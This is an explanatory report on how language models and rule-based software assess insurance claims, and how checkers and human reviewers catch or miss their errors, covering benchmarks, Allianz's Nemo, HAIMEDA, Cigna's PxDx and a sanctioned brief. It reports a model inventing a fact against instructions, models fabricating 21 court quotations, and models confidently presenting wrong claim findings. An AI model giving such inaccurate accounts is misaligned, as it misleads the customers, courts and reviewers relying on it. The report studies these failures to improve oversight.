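GPT-5.6 Sol also made the wrong decision in about one in seven of the files where it judged every rule correctly. When it got at least one rule wrong, it made the wrong decision about one time in four. Judging every rule correctly was a weaker sign of a correct decision than one would expect, probably because Zhang and colleagues asked for the rules, the modules and the decision in separate requests, so the model never had to base its decision on its own rule answers. "Accumulation along the chain" is a slightly misleading description of this test, because an early error could not directly affect later answers, as it could in a pipeline that passes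 rule answers on to the next step.

A correct decision made for the wrong reason can still do harm. Suppose a model wrongly concludes that Ana Bregman was doing paid work and that the exclusion doesn't cover falls on stairs. The insurer correctly pays her €610, but its records now wrongly list her as a paid removal worker. A correct refusal for the wrong reason is worse, because the customer appeals against the reason given in the letter.

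A model that reaches the right answer for the wrong reasons can also go wrong when the facts change. Zhang and colleagues looked at modules that a model had judged correctly in the base claim but whose correct answer was the opposite in a variant. The models got 29% to 40% of those variants wrong. An insurer can test its own pipeline the same way by changing one fact in an old file. If Bregman's claim form now says that she received €80 for the move, the exclusion for paid work should apply. If the pipeline still pays €610, it isn't using that sentence, whatever reasons it gives.

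### What two models should compare

Zhang and colleagues tested single models without a checker, so the consequences for pipelines are inferences. The most direct inference is that comparing final decisions misses most of the errors. If two models both decide to pay a claim, the software records agreement, even if one misread the waiting period and the other misread an exclusion.

Comparing the models' answers on every rule would instead send too many files to a reviewer. If GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash made independent errors, they would disagree on about 9% of rules, and about 90% of the files would contain at least one disagreement. Overlapping errors would reduce the number of disagreements, but a reviewer would still see most of the files. A workable compromise is to have software calculate the payment under both answers to each disputed rule and send the file to a person if the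 payments differ. Otherwise, the software records the dispute and lets the file proceed, although a person should probably always check the reasons for a proposed refusal.

An insurer could also limit the work by getting a second opinion on only one module, and cause would be the best choice. All six models did worst on cause, which they judged correctly in 70% to 76% of files. GPT-5.6 Sol got 93% right on eligibility and 92% on coverage. Zhang and colleagues emphasise that this model's cause errors came with a wrong decision less often (42% of the time) than its eligibility errors (63%) or coverage errors (59%). But cause errors were so common that they still accompanied about 425 of its roughly 750 wrong decisions, more than twice as many as either of the other types.

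No comparison between models would catch every rule error. GPT-5.6 Sol misjudged one rule, on whether an expense falls under a contractual exclusion, in 44% of the property claims. If there were 1,250 property claims, which is consistent with the published percentages, this rule produced about a seventh of all the model's rule errors. It was also Gemini 3.8 Flash's most frequent error, at 39%.

A different property rule is more worrying. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash got it wrong in 76.6% of the claims and Qwen3.8-Flash in 75.8%. Those rates add up to more than 100%, so both models must have been wrong in at least 52% of the claims. When these two models from different companies agreed on this rule, they were wrong at least three-quarters of the time.

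Random guessing would have done better on that rule, so the two models probably applied it consistently but differently from the experts. The rule texts are proprietary, so outsiders cannot find the cause. An overall accuracy of 87% or 92% would not reveal such cases, but an insurer can find them in its own rules by having an expert judge a few dozen old files and counting the errors for each rule separately.

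### Leaving the calculation to software

Models sometimes got the amount wrong even when they judged the relevant rules correctly. Zhang and colleagues selected pairs in which a model had calculated the base amount correctly and had judged every changed rule correctly in both versions. In 9% to 19% of these pairs, the model still got the variant's amount wrong. The researchers counted an amount as correct if it was within one yuan or 0.01% of the true amount, whichever was larger.

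Some of these failures will have come from a wrong payout decision or from a fact that no changed rule covered, rather than from arithmetic. The most that software could add is the difference between each model's two scores. If it had calculated every amount correctly whenever the model's decision was right, Gemini 3.8 Flash would have gained 6 percentage points and Qwen3.5-27B nearly 27. The formula in the medical example needs only a handful of inputs, so writing it once takes little work.

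The case for letting software derive the payout *decision* from the model's rule answers is weaker. The experts' formulas are designed to give the right decision when every rule answer is right, but GPT-5.6 Sol answered every rule correctly in only 36.9% of files. In the rest, wrong answers may or may not change the decision, so software could do better or worse than the 80% the model reached by deciding directly. As with the German billing checker, the better method probably depends on the model, and an insurer should test both on the same files before choosing.

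### Synthetic files and newer models

The synthetic files don't reproduce the missing and conflicting evidence found in real claims, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the files and was later tested on them, which could have given it an advantage. To check this, the researchers had DeepSeek-V4-pro write a second set, and no model's accuracy on any type of insurance changed by more than 1.1 percentage points.

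The other main limit is that InsClaimBench did not test Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra, which were the two leading models by mid-November 2026, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). They would presumably score higher, but tests on real documents suggest that models still get single answers right more often than complete files.

Surge AI, which produces data for training and testing models, built one such test, GDP.pdf, from 100 tasks that professionals wrote about long documents in their own fields. Each task has about 13 criteria, and a model gets credit only if it meets all of them. GPT-5.5 met 77% of the criteria but met all of them on only 25% of the tasks. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) measured 28.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 33.2% for the newer GPT-6 Astra. Gemini 4 Neon now has the best score in Artificial Analysis'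 *GDP.pdf Benchmark*, at 33.4%.

Those scores look worse than the models' everyday performance because Surge AI kept only questions that at least two leading models had failed, and because an answer can fail over one minor criterion. One answer about a genetic disorder met ten of its 11 criteria but failed because it listed a related syndrome as a separate subtype. The top score is somewhat higher on Artificial Analysis' *MLCR-AA*, which uses long medical records of the kind that claims staff read. Claude Fable 5.2 leads that benchmark with a pass rate of 43.9%.

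One of Surge AI's tasks is an insurance claim for hail damage. The handler has to determine from photographs of a roof and a map of the storm's path whether there was damage and whether the storm caused it. Surge AI reports that models placed the house inside the hail zone although the map showed it outside, overlooked visible hail damage in the photographs, and missed some bird droppings. They presented the result confidently in a neat table. Questions of cause were also the weak point in InsClaimBench. The hail claim relied on visual evidence, where extra reasoning helps least.

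### Seven bicycle claims

A smaller British study did include a critic, and its test claims came from real customers. Mostert and Altahhan (2025), in *Self-Refining Language Models to Assess Insurance Claims*, adapted seven claims that customers had submitted to the bicycle insurer Sundays. One model played three roles in turn:

1. As claims handler, it listed reasons against the claim, then reasons for it, reached a verdict and wrote to the customer.
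2. As an annoyed customer, it objected to anything in the letter that seemed wrong or unreasonable.
3. As an independent adjudicator, it compared the letter and the complaint with the policy and recommended changes.

The handler then wrote a second version. A letter passed if it didn't approve an invalid claim, requested all the evidence needed, made no impossible demands and didn't contradict itself. None of these criteria explicitly covers refusing a valid claim.

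| Model | Letters that passed, first version | Letters that passed, second version | Fixed | Made worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4 of 7 | 6 of 7 | 3 | 1 |
| GPT-4o mini | 3 of 7 | 5 of 7 | 2 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1 of 7 | 1 of 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Mistral Nemo | 0 of 7 | 0 of 7 | 0 | 0 |

Mostert and Altahhan describe the two GPT models' improvement as significant, but six fixes and two new failures among 28 letters could easily be due to chance. Llama's total stayed the same because one letter improved and another got worse. All four models are obsolete, and the study is more useful for its individual cases than for its pass rates.

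In one case, a customer's bicycle disappeared from a rack at the office. The first letter asked for photographs or witness statements to prove that the customer had locked it properly, which hardly any cyclist could provide. The customer role objected, the adjudicator agreed, and the second letter asked for a written statement instead. But the customer role also objected to handing over the remains of the lock, which the policy requires. The adjudicator recommended accepting a police reference number in their place, and the second letter asked for the remains only "if available".

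So the critique removed an unreasonable demand and relaxed a legitimate one in the same round. The underwriting critic probably made its agent more cautious, whereas a critic playing a customer pushes its agent to be less cautious. An insurer that uses only one of these critics can expect its remaining errors to lean the same way as that critic.

In the customer role, GPT-4o mini also made up a fact. The policy doesn't cover a bicycle left unattended for more than 18 hours, and in one claim the owner had left it on a street for several days. GPT-4o mini wrote that the time was well within the limit, despite instructions not to add new information. GPT-4o mini's letter on this claim failed in both versions, so the false statement may not have changed the outcome, but it was in the material the adjudicator used. A pipeline should therefore require evidence spans from the critic too, at least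 for objections that rest on a fact about the claim.

Other failures came from missing data. The models asked customers to confirm where they lived and when they had reported the loss, although an insurer usually has both on record. They also asked customers to confirm that they would pay the excess (the British term for a deductible), although an insurer just subtracts it from the payment. The insurer should give the model the policy record at the start. Another round of criticism would help little, because the critic lacks the data too.

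## Two systems in use: Allianz's storm claims and medical device assessment reports

The insurer Allianz launched Nemo in Australia in July 2025. Unlike the models that assessed the bicycle claims, Nemo looks up one fact, the weather, outside the claim file. HAIMEDA, which a German expert has used to write reports on damaged medical devices, instead compares each draft closely with the case file.

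### Laura's spoiled food

After a storm cuts the power, many customers come home to a refrigerator full of spoiled food. Their claims are small and simple, but they arrive just when claims staff are busy with more serious damage. Nemo handles these claims up to 500 Australian dollars (AUD). Allianz's *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue* gives the example of Laura in Adelaide, who loses AUD 250 worth of food in a 20-hour power cut and files a claim online. Seven AI agents then process it:

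1. The planner agent starts the workflow.
2. The cyber agent oversees data security.
3. The coverage agent verifies that Laura's policy covers food spoiled because of severe weather.
4. The weather agent looks for a weather event that matches the claim.
5. The fraud agent looks for signs of fraud.
6. The payout agent determines the amount and reports it to the planner.
7. The audit agent reviews the process, summarises what the other agents decided and passes the summary to a claims handler.

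The handler decides whether to pay. Less than five minutes pass between Laura's filing and this final review.

Most of the seven agents do separate parts of the work, so they don't provide seven layers of checking. The coverage, weather and fraud agents each test a different aspect of Laura's claim, and only the audit agent reviews what the others did. If the coverage agent misreads the policy, the weather agent is not set up to catch the mistake.

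Allianz has not published enough detail to show how much that review adds. The company doesn't say whether the audit agent uses a different model from the other agents, or whether it sees Laura's original claim or only their conclusions. If it sees only the conclusions, it could notice a skipped step or a contradiction, but not a misread policy. Allianz announced a partnership with Anthropic in January 2026, but Nemo was already running by then, so the announcement doesn't establish which model the agents use.

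The audit agent also writes the summary for the handler. Any fact it overlooks will probably be missing from the summary too, so the handler should see the claim itself alongside the summary.

### What Allianz has published about Nemo

Most of the published results concern speed. In its account of Laura's claim, Allianz reports that Nemo cut processing and settlement time by 80%, from four days or more. Allianz's *For People. For Pets. For Trust* reports a drop from around seven days to less than one, which would be a cut of more than 85%. In April 2026, Allianz Australia (2026) was more cautious, describing Nemo as "piloted in Australia" with the "potential" to save around 80%. Nemo is probably much faster than the old process, but the company hasn't said how many claims Nemo has handled.

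Allianz also describes several safeguards. Potential rejections go to experienced claims handlers, and the company trains staff in how to challenge the agents' recommendations. Management dashboards compare the agents' outputs with actual claim outcomes to detect deviations early.

The dashboards can show that handlers have started to overrule the agents more often, which would be a useful warning. They are less useful for measuring accuracy, because handlers see the agents' recommendation before deciding. Suppose Laura's neighbour also claims AUD 250 but never lost power. If Nemo recommends payment and the handler agrees, the dashboard records a match even though the claim is invalid.

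Allianz has not published its error rate, how often handlers overrule the agents, or how often claims are wrongly refused. It could estimate all three by having a second handler decide a random sample of settled claims again without seeing the agents' output. If 300 such claims contained no errors, the true error rate would probably be below 1%. The second handler would need a way to check the facts, or they would approve the neighbour's claim again.

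Sending only the potential rejections to experienced staff makes wrongful refusals less likely than wrongful payments. This seems reasonable for such small sums. If further enquiries cost AUD 50 per claim, they would save money on claims of AUD 250 only if more than one claim in five was false.

### Pet claims without a human decision

When Allianz launched Nemo, it stressed that a person makes every payment decision. Allianz automates more in its German pet insurance, where it reports that it processed 49.7% of claims fully automatically in 2025. It pays simple claims there within a few hours.

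Customers upload invoices, and software converts them to text. AI models then validate important fields, such as the invoice date and policy number, and compare them with the policy data. The system sends uncertain cases to a person.

A less precise figure appeared in February 2026, when *Allianz Versicherungs-AG überarbeitet Tierkrankenversicherung und erweitert Tarifstruktur* (Fiedler, 2026) reported Allianz's statement that automated processes could handle and pay more than 40% of digitally submitted invoices within hours. The two figures are compatible, although they may cover different things. Allianz does not appear to have published a figure for 2026.

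Referring uncertain cases to a person helps with blurred scans and unclear handwriting. It probably helps less with forgery, because a clean forged file may be easier to read than a crumpled genuine receipt. Complaints won't reveal missed forgeries either, since customers rarely complain about being paid too much.

### A source that the claimant didn't write

A checker that reads only the file can show that the draft matches the documents and that the documents match each other, but not that the documents are true. Suppose 100 of 10,000 claim files contain an invented invoice with a plausible date, correct sums and a treatment that fits the diagnosis. Two checkers that each catch 70% of drafting errors may catch none of these invoices, even if they use models from different companies. Checking the invoices against an outside source that contradicts half of the invented ones would expose 50.

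Nemo's weather agent makes this second kind of check. It compares what Laura wrote on the claim form with weather records, which she doesn't control. The coverage agent presumably uses her policy, which she doesn't control either, but the policy can't show whether there was a storm.

Checking a document against an outside source tests only the fact that the source records. The first row of the table shows the check Allianz describes, and the other rows show possible equivalents.

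| Claim or document | Outside source | What the source can confirm | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoiled food | Weather records | A storm hit the area | Whether the power failed at this address |
| Spoiled food | The grid operator's records | The power failed there, and for how long | What was in the refrigerator |
| Delayed flight | The airport's records | The length of the delay | Whether the customer was on board |
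| Ana Bregman's follow-up visit | Bregman herself | Whether she went to the clinic | Whether €90 was the right price |
| Bank statement in a loan file | The bank that issued it | The account holder and the balance | Whether the money was borrowed |

Asking Bregman works because only the clinic profits from billing for a visit that never happened. It would not help if she were in on the fraud.

Outside data can also cast doubt on honest claims. If a single gust brings down a branch on Laura's power line, the weather records may show nothing unusual. A claim that doesn't match the records should therefore go to a person rather than be refused automatically.

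Allianz is considering similar systems for travel delays, simple car claims and property damage. Travel delays suit this design because airlines and airports record them. A simple car claim, such as one for a scratched door, would depend much more on the customer's photographs because there is usually no independent record of the damage.

### Photographs and documents made with AI

Aviva (2026), a British insurer, also sees AI-generated images and manipulated documents most often in car insurance. It says such claims are increasing but doesn't give a count. Its figure of more than 18,400 suspect claims in 2025, worth £233 million, covers every kind of fraud, including genuine claims that customers exaggerated. Australian insurers say their defences haven't kept pace with doctored photos and invented paperwork, according to Insurance Business' *AI is making fake claims easy. Australia's insurers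 are fighting back together* (2026).

Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026), in *Can You Trust What You See?*, tested whether people and models can recognise such images. They collected 200 real photographs of the kind people submit in disputes, including spoiled food, damaged cars and receipts. Six image generators produced a counterpart to each. The 136 participants, who had no special training, judged 64.8% of the images correctly. On images from the two best generators, they did no better than chance.

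Four models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, never labelled a real photograph as fake, but on average they detected only 5.9% of the images from one of the two best generators. If their errors were independent, at least one of the four would detect about 22% of those images. Tan and colleagues found that the models' errors were strongly correlated, so the real figure must be lower. Newer models may do better, but they will also have to check images from newer generators.

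An insurer could still use such a model, because on this evidence its rare flags are nearly always right. But the insurer should not treat a photograph as genuine just because no model flagged it. People's errors were largely uncorrelated with the models' errors, so a person may catch some fakes that every model misses, although not reliably when the generator is good.

Tan and colleagues recommend combining trained reviewers and models with provenance records such as Content Credentials, which attach a signed history to an image file. A valid record can show where a picture came from, but many genuine photographs don't have one, so a missing record proves little.

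Forged documents were also hard to recognise by eye. In *Can Loan Processors and Underwriters Spot AI-Edited Statements?* (Ren, Shen and colleagues, 2026), AI agents edited 47 genuine bank statements, pay stubs, tax forms and similar documents belonging to one of the researchers. The agents replaced his identity with those of three fictitious loan applicants and left the amounts, dates and balances unchanged. Three people who had worked as underwriters or loan processors each reviewed one applicant's documents, without being told that any were forged.

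They returned 132 judgments, and only 14 (10.6%) identified a real trace of the editing. All 14 concerned an identifier, such as an account or taxpayer number, that didn't match elsewhere. The researchers had noticed these mismatches and deliberately left them in.

| Mismatched identifiers | Judgments | Found a real trace of editing |
|---|---|---|
| Within the document | 23 | 9 (39%) |
| Only between documents | 78 | 5 (6%) |
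| None | 31 | 0 |

The reviewers also remarked on the appearance of some statements, for example an inconsistent background, but the genuine statements had the same background.

Coded rules should do better than people on the first two rows, because software can compare every account number in a file with every other. In this test, 101 of the 132 reviewed documents contained a mismatch of some kind. Software might not find all of them, since Ren and colleagues could compare the documents with the originals. Differing account numbers may also be genuine, because an applicant can have several accounts. On the last row, people and rules have nothing to compare, so the bank would have to ask the issuer.

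The test involved only three reviewers, who earned $25 or $30 each. It included no genuine documents, so it can't show how often the reviewers would have raised a false alarm. Ren and some of the other researchers have an interest in the subject through Scam.ai, a fraud-detection company.

Another outside source is the claims that other insurers have received. In March 2026, *AI fraud arms race forces insurers and brokers on to the front* (Wood, 2026) described a national platform that the Insurance Council of Australia was introducing to find patterns across companies before they pay. If someone sends the same invoice to two insurers, each file may look normal until somebody compares them.

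### How HAIMEDA checks a report

HAIMEDA's automatic checks test whether a report matches the information that its author entered, without using outside sources. Sigloch and Benzmüller (2026) describe the system in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of LLM Outputs for Data-Sensitive Domains*. They built it with one German expert, who assesses damaged medical devices for insurers, courts and public authorities. He inspects devices on site, so he can recognise some false information that the software would accept.

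Confidentiality rules and contracts prevent the expert from sending case files to an outside company. HAIMEDA therefore runs entirely on local hardware. Its first model is small, with 8 billion parameters, and was further trained on 899 old assessment reports.

Coded rules make the first check, before the model writes anything. For a description of the damage, the input must include either the device's type, category and serial number, or its category, a description of the damage and the party concerned. If neither set is complete, the software blocks the model, which might otherwise invent the missing details. If the input contains a safety-critical term, the rules also require a failure mode and a risk class. An insurer could use the same method to stop a model from drafting a finding on Bregman's claim until her doctor's note is in the file.

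After the model writes a chapter, software extracts dates, numbers, identifiers, key phrases and whole statements from both the input and the draft and compares them. Anything that appears only in the draft may be unsupported, and anything that appears only in the input may be an omission.

Dates, numbers and identifiers have to match the input, although the format may differ. In an example from Sigloch and Benzmüller, the software accepts 03.11.2024 for 2024-11-03 but flags the serial number BF-1HTJO because it ends in the letter O, while the one in the input, BF-1HTJ0, ends in a zero.

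The software can't compare free text so strictly, because a good report rewords its source. Instead, it combines several measures of how similar two statements are into a score. Some measures count shared words. Others compare *embeddings*, which are lists of numbers that a small neural network assigns to sentences so that similar meanings get similar numbers. At the default setting, a combined score of about 45 out of 100 can count as a match if the measures agree reasonably well.

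### What HAIMEDA caught and missed

Sigloch and Benzmüller ran 100 tests on each component, using authentic statements, versions with planted errors and versions with important information removed.

| What the software checked | Method | Unsupported content caught | Missing content caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required input, before writing | Coded rules | Not applicable | 100% |
| Dates, numbers and identifiers | Pattern matching | 83% | 90% |
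| Key phrases | Rules about meaning | 76% | 90% |
| Whole statements | Similarity score | 72% | 65% |

The 100% figure measures only whether the entries were present. The software compares dates, numbers and identifiers exactly, so most of the errors it missed were probably in values it had failed to recognise in the text. Sigloch and Benzmüller mention slightly altered identifiers within sentences as a typical problem.

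Two other kinds of error were also hard to catch because they can closely resemble true statements. The model sometimes added stock phrases learned from old reports, which suited the chapter but not the case. It also described events in more detail than the input supported.

Similarity is a particularly poor test when one word reverses the meaning. All seven words of "She took money for carrying the boxes" also appear in "She took no money for carrying the boxes". The two sentences could easily score as a match, although Bregman's claim would depend on the difference. A language model that read both would be more likely to detect the "no".

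Sigloch and Benzmüller didn't test a language model as a checker because they expected it to share the biases that cause hallucinations. A local model from another family might still have caught some of the statements the system missed. Speed is unlikely to be the deciding factor, since the existing check of whole statements took an average of 16.6 seconds per chapter.

Omitted statements were the hardest to catch. The software detects a fact the model left out by finding no similar sentence, so it may miss the omission if another sentence on the same subject is similar enough.

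The results also lack a false-alarm rate, although the tests included correct statements. Sigloch and Benzmüller chose the default setting using sample cases and didn't systematically compare it with the others.

### Less writing and more review

The expert completed three reports with HAIMEDA and three of similar scope without it. With HAIMEDA, writing took 50% less time and document research 33% less, but the final review took twice as long. Overall, he spent 30% less time.

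These percentages are consistent only if the final review took at most 13% of his time before HAIMEDA. With HAIMEDA, it could take up to 38%. An organisation that spends a larger share of its time on review would save less. If review took a third of the time and writing the rest, doubling the review time would cancel the whole gain.

Sigloch and Benzmüller don't say how much of the extra review time was spent correcting real errors rather than dismissing false alarms. They also didn't test whether the expert became too ready to accept the model's text. The time saving is only a rough indication because it comes from six reports and one person. The expert rated the system's usability at 62.5 out of 100.

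## What the person who signs adds: Cigna's denials and a court brief

Many pipelines, including Allianz's Nemo, leave the final decision to a person, but what that person adds depends on what they look at before deciding. The expert who tested HAIMEDA had inspected the devices himself, and his final review took twice as long as before. Doctors at the US health insurer Cigna reportedly spent about a second on each claim denial they signed.

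### How Cigna's doctors signed denials

Cigna's system, PxDx (short for "procedure to diagnosis"), contains no language model. It is a coded rule with a doctor at the end. In 2023, ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, described how it worked, drawing on internal documents and interviews with former employees:

1. Cigna keeps a list of tests and treatments and of the conditions for which it accepts each one.
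2. After a patient has had the treatment, software compares the procedure on the claim with the diagnosis.
3. If the two match, Cigna can pay automatically.
4. If they don't match, the software sends the claim to a medical director, a doctor whom Cigna employs, for denial as not medically necessary.
5. The medical director signs the denials in batches, without opening the patients' files.

One former Cigna doctor said that signing 50 denials took ten seconds. According to the documents, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, at an average of 1.2 seconds each. One doctor denied 121,000 of them, which is about 40 hours of work at the average speed. At one minute each, they would have taken about 2,000 hours, or roughly a working year.

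The system made it worthwhile to refuse claims that Cigna had previously paid without review. An ordinary denial involved a nurse and a doctor and could cost a few hundred dollars to process, about as much as many of the tests. In 2014, Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the list. It expected to refuse more than 17,800 claims a year and save about $2.4 million, or $135 per refused claim. An ordinary review of each claim would probably have cost more than that, so the saving depended on doctors skipping the review.

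None of this shows how many denials were wrong. A mismatch between test and diagnosis can be a good reason to refuse payment, and Alan Muney, the doctor who led the system's development, said the system was meant to stop claims for unneeded or even harmful care. But a medical director who sees only the codes has no more information than the software, and so can't catch the error when the patient's record contains a good reason for the test.

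Nick van Terheyden, a physician, had a $350 blood test that confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. Cigna refused to pay, and he appealed. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because the records showed no earlier deficiency, although the test was meant to find out whether he was deficient. Seven months after the test, an outside doctor reviewed the medical record and found the test justified, and Cigna paid. The second doctor's reasoning suggests that consulting the records isn't enough if the reviewer asks the wrong question.

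Cigna estimated that 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial. At that rate, 300,000 denials would lead to 15,000 appeals, and nobody would recheck the other 285,000. An insurer that measures its errors by successful appeals will therefore miss most wrongful denials.

### Cigna's reply and the lawsuit

Cigna disputes this account and told ProPublica it was "incorrect" to say its doctors could reject claims without examining them. In a press release, Cigna (2023) described PxDx as software that matches codes, "not artificial intelligence or an algorithm", and said that it speeds up payments for common, relatively cheap procedures. The company also says the review takes place after treatment, so it doesn't stop anyone from receiving care. Van Terheyden received a bill, although Cigna says most patients pay nothing extra even when it denies a claim, according to a statement quoted in InsuranceNewsNet's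 *Cigna says 4th lawsuit still shows no evidence of improper claim denials*.

Several patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. The US District Court for the Eastern District of California issued the first detailed ruling, *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). A judge deciding a motion to dismiss generally assumes that the plaintiffs' allegations are true and asks whether they would amount to a violation, so the order doesn't establish that Cigna's doctors worked as the plaintiffs allege.

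The patients' insurance plans promised that a medical director would decide whether a treatment was medically necessary. Cigna argued that its process kept this promise because doctors approved or denied the claims. The judge rejected the idea that an algorithm may decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". He also found that doctors who spend 1.2 seconds on a request can't even oversee the algorithm.

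Cigna won on other points. It presented evidence that PxDx had not processed the insurance claims of three of the six plaintiffs, including Suzanne Kisting-Leung, after whom the case is named. The plaintiffs had no evidence to the contrary, so the judge dismissed those three plaintiffs' legal claims about the use of PxDx. He also dismissed all six plaintiffs' legal claims for the unpaid benefits themselves, but allowed them to amend their complaint.

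In its formal answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) again denied that PxDx is an algorithm and denied the allegations about speed and volume. It admitted using PxDx to determine whether certain services were medically necessary.

In August 2026, lawyers for both sides of the case filed a *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). Two of the original plaintiffs remained, and Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. The lawyers proposed a March 2027 deadline for their arguments on whether the two plaintiffs can represent other patients. The existing schedule put the trial in November 2027. A similar class action over PxDx is under way in Connecticut.

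### A brief that nobody read

Unlike the person in the Cigna case, who signed what coded rules had selected, the lawyer in the California Court of Appeal's *Noland v. Land* (2025) signed briefs that language models had rewritten and checked. His client was a leasing agent appealing a loss in a dispute over pay and commission. The lawyer drafted the briefs himself, had ChatGPT "enhance" them, and ran the results through other AI platforms to look for errors. He then filed the briefs without reading the enhanced versions.

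In the opening brief, 21 of the 23 quotations from court decisions were fabricated. The reply brief contained many more. The lawyer said he hadn't known that language models invent sources. The court accepted this but still ordered him to pay $10,000, give his client a copy of the decision, and confirm that he had done so. It also had a copy sent to the State Bar, which regulates California's lawyers. The client also lost the appeal, because her arguments had no merit even without the false quotations.

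Claude, Gemini and Grok checked the brief, according to *Four AIs, 21 fabrications, one $10,000 sanction* (Mixon, 2025). The models may have amplified each other's fabrications, as Mixon, a managing attorney at the same court, writes, but the court describes the checking only briefly. The lawyer blamed all four systems for the false citations, so it is unclear whether the checkers invented some of them or just failed to remove ChatGPT's. It is also unclear what he asked the checkers to do and whether they could search a case database. The false quotations sounded plausible, which is all a model can judge without access to the cited decisions.

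The opposing lawyer also missed the fabrications. He apparently learned of them only when the court demanded an explanation, so the court didn't award his side any of the $10,000. The judges discovered the fabrications by looking for the cited cases and reading them.

### What a look-up would have caught

Software could have done part of the judges' work. The brief's false citations differ in how much checking it takes to expose them:

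| Case cited | What was wrong | Simplest check that exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| *Goldstine v. Liberty Mutual* | The case appears not to exist | Search for the case |
| *Regency Health Services v. Superior Court* | The case exists, but the quotation isn't in it | Search the decision for the quotation |
| *Schimmel v. Levin* | The brief cites it on summary judgment, which the decision never mentions | Search the decision for the subject |
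| *Peake v. Underwood* | The brief cites it on penalties for a repeated motion, but it concerns penalties for a frivolous complaint | Read the decision |

Searching for each quotation would have flagged all 21 fabrications without a language model. The German billing checker tests quotations from doctors' notes the same way, but neither check shows whether a real source supports the claim it is cited for. *Peake* is a real case about penalties for frivolous filings, so a search would find its name and key terms. Someone has to read the case to notice that it doesn't support the lawyer's point.

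A model that receives the decision and the sentence citing it could help with that last step, but a person should confirm the result. Checking a brief's citations also doesn't reveal a decision that the brief should discuss but omits. In 2005, California's Supreme Court had decided the main procedural question against the lawyer's position. A search limited to the cases he relied on might never have led to that decision.

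### How well people catch a model's mistakes

Neither case measures how often a reviewer catches errors. Experiments can, because the researchers know which outputs are wrong.

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) gave 457 US clinicians descriptions of patients with acute breathing failure. Without AI, the clinicians' diagnoses were right 73.0% of the time. Advice from an ordinary model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, while advice from a model the researchers had deliberately biased lowered it by 11.3 points. The clinicians could have ignored the bad advice, but often they didn't. Showing them which parts of the X-ray the model had relied on didn't significantly reduce the drop in accuracy.

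Training in using AI doesn't prevent this either. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) gave six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT to 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed a course on AI. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three cases. That group scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the group with sound advice. If the whole difference came from the three cases with errors, the first group's scores on those cases were about 23 points lower. Researchers call this tendency to follow a machine's wrong advice *automation bias*.

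In *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues, 2024), 28 pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then with AI advice. The advice improved their estimates overall, but in 7% of cases it led them to abandon a good estimate for a worse one. A time limit didn't make this more frequent, though it seemed to make the errors larger. The experts still looked at the images under the time limit, so the result can't be extended to reviews that take 1.2 seconds per claim.

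Rare errors are harder to catch than common ones. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to look for a tool among other objects in cluttered images. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Reading a claim is a different task, but this result suggests that good checks, by making errors rarer, can make the remaining ones easier to miss. In the earlier example of 10,000 files, someone who reads the unflagged ones will see about 36 correct drafts for every wrong one, and will probably become less likely to notice the wrong one.

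People also seem to look less carefully when something else has already checked the work. *Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023) tested this with 42 people who searched images of circuit boards for defects. Half worked alone, and half received boards on which a robot had already marked the defects it found. Towards the end, the robot missed five defects. The people working alone found 4.2 of these on average, and those working after the robot found 3.3. The study is small, but the two groups spent about the same amount of time and searched about as much of each board. This matters for insurers because a log of how long a reviewer had a file open would not have shown the difference.

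A pipeline that displays "passed all checks" above a draft may therefore weaken the final human review. An insurer could hide that message until the reviewer has made a first decision. This takes more time, so it makes most sense for refusals and large payments.

### Where review helped

People improve results when they examine the original material and have a reason to concentrate. In Gosmar and Zenezini's invoice pipeline, reviewers saw the document on screen beside the doubtful fields, and their corrections raised accuracy from 92.5% to 98.5%.

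The largest test is the Swedish trial *Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence* (Hernström et al., 2025), which randomly assigned about 106,000 women to one of two breast cancer screening procedures. In the standard procedure, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the other, software scored each mammogram for risk, and one radiologist read those with lower scores while two read those with the highest, with suspicious areas marked on the image. The software-assisted procedure found 338 cancers and the standard one found 262, in groups of nearly equal size. False alarms did not rise significantly, and the radiologists did 44% fewer readings.

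In this trial, software determined how much human attention each image received, but a radiologist examined every image. PxDx also used software to sort cases, but it sent doctors decisions to sign without the evidence. The Swedish radiologists could also see most of what they needed in a mammogram on one screen, an advantage few claims reviewers have. Bregman's reviewer, for example, has to compare a policy, a form, a doctor's note and an invoice.

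### What the law requires of the human decision

When the patients sued Cigna, California law already allowed only a licensed physician or another competent, licensed health professional to deny a request for care on grounds of medical necessity (Health and Safety Code section 1367.01(e)). The US District Court for the Eastern District of California applied this provision to the alleged 1.2-second reviews and found that the plaintiffs had described a violation.

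Since January 2025, a newer California law, Senate Bill 1120, has regulated any "artificial intelligence, algorithm, or other software tool" that a health plan uses to review medical necessity, so an insurer can't avoid the law by arguing that its code-matching program isn't an algorithm. The tool itself may not deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. The health professional who decides must consider the treating provider's recommendation, the patient's medical history and their individual circumstances, which a doctor who sees only two mismatched codes can't do.

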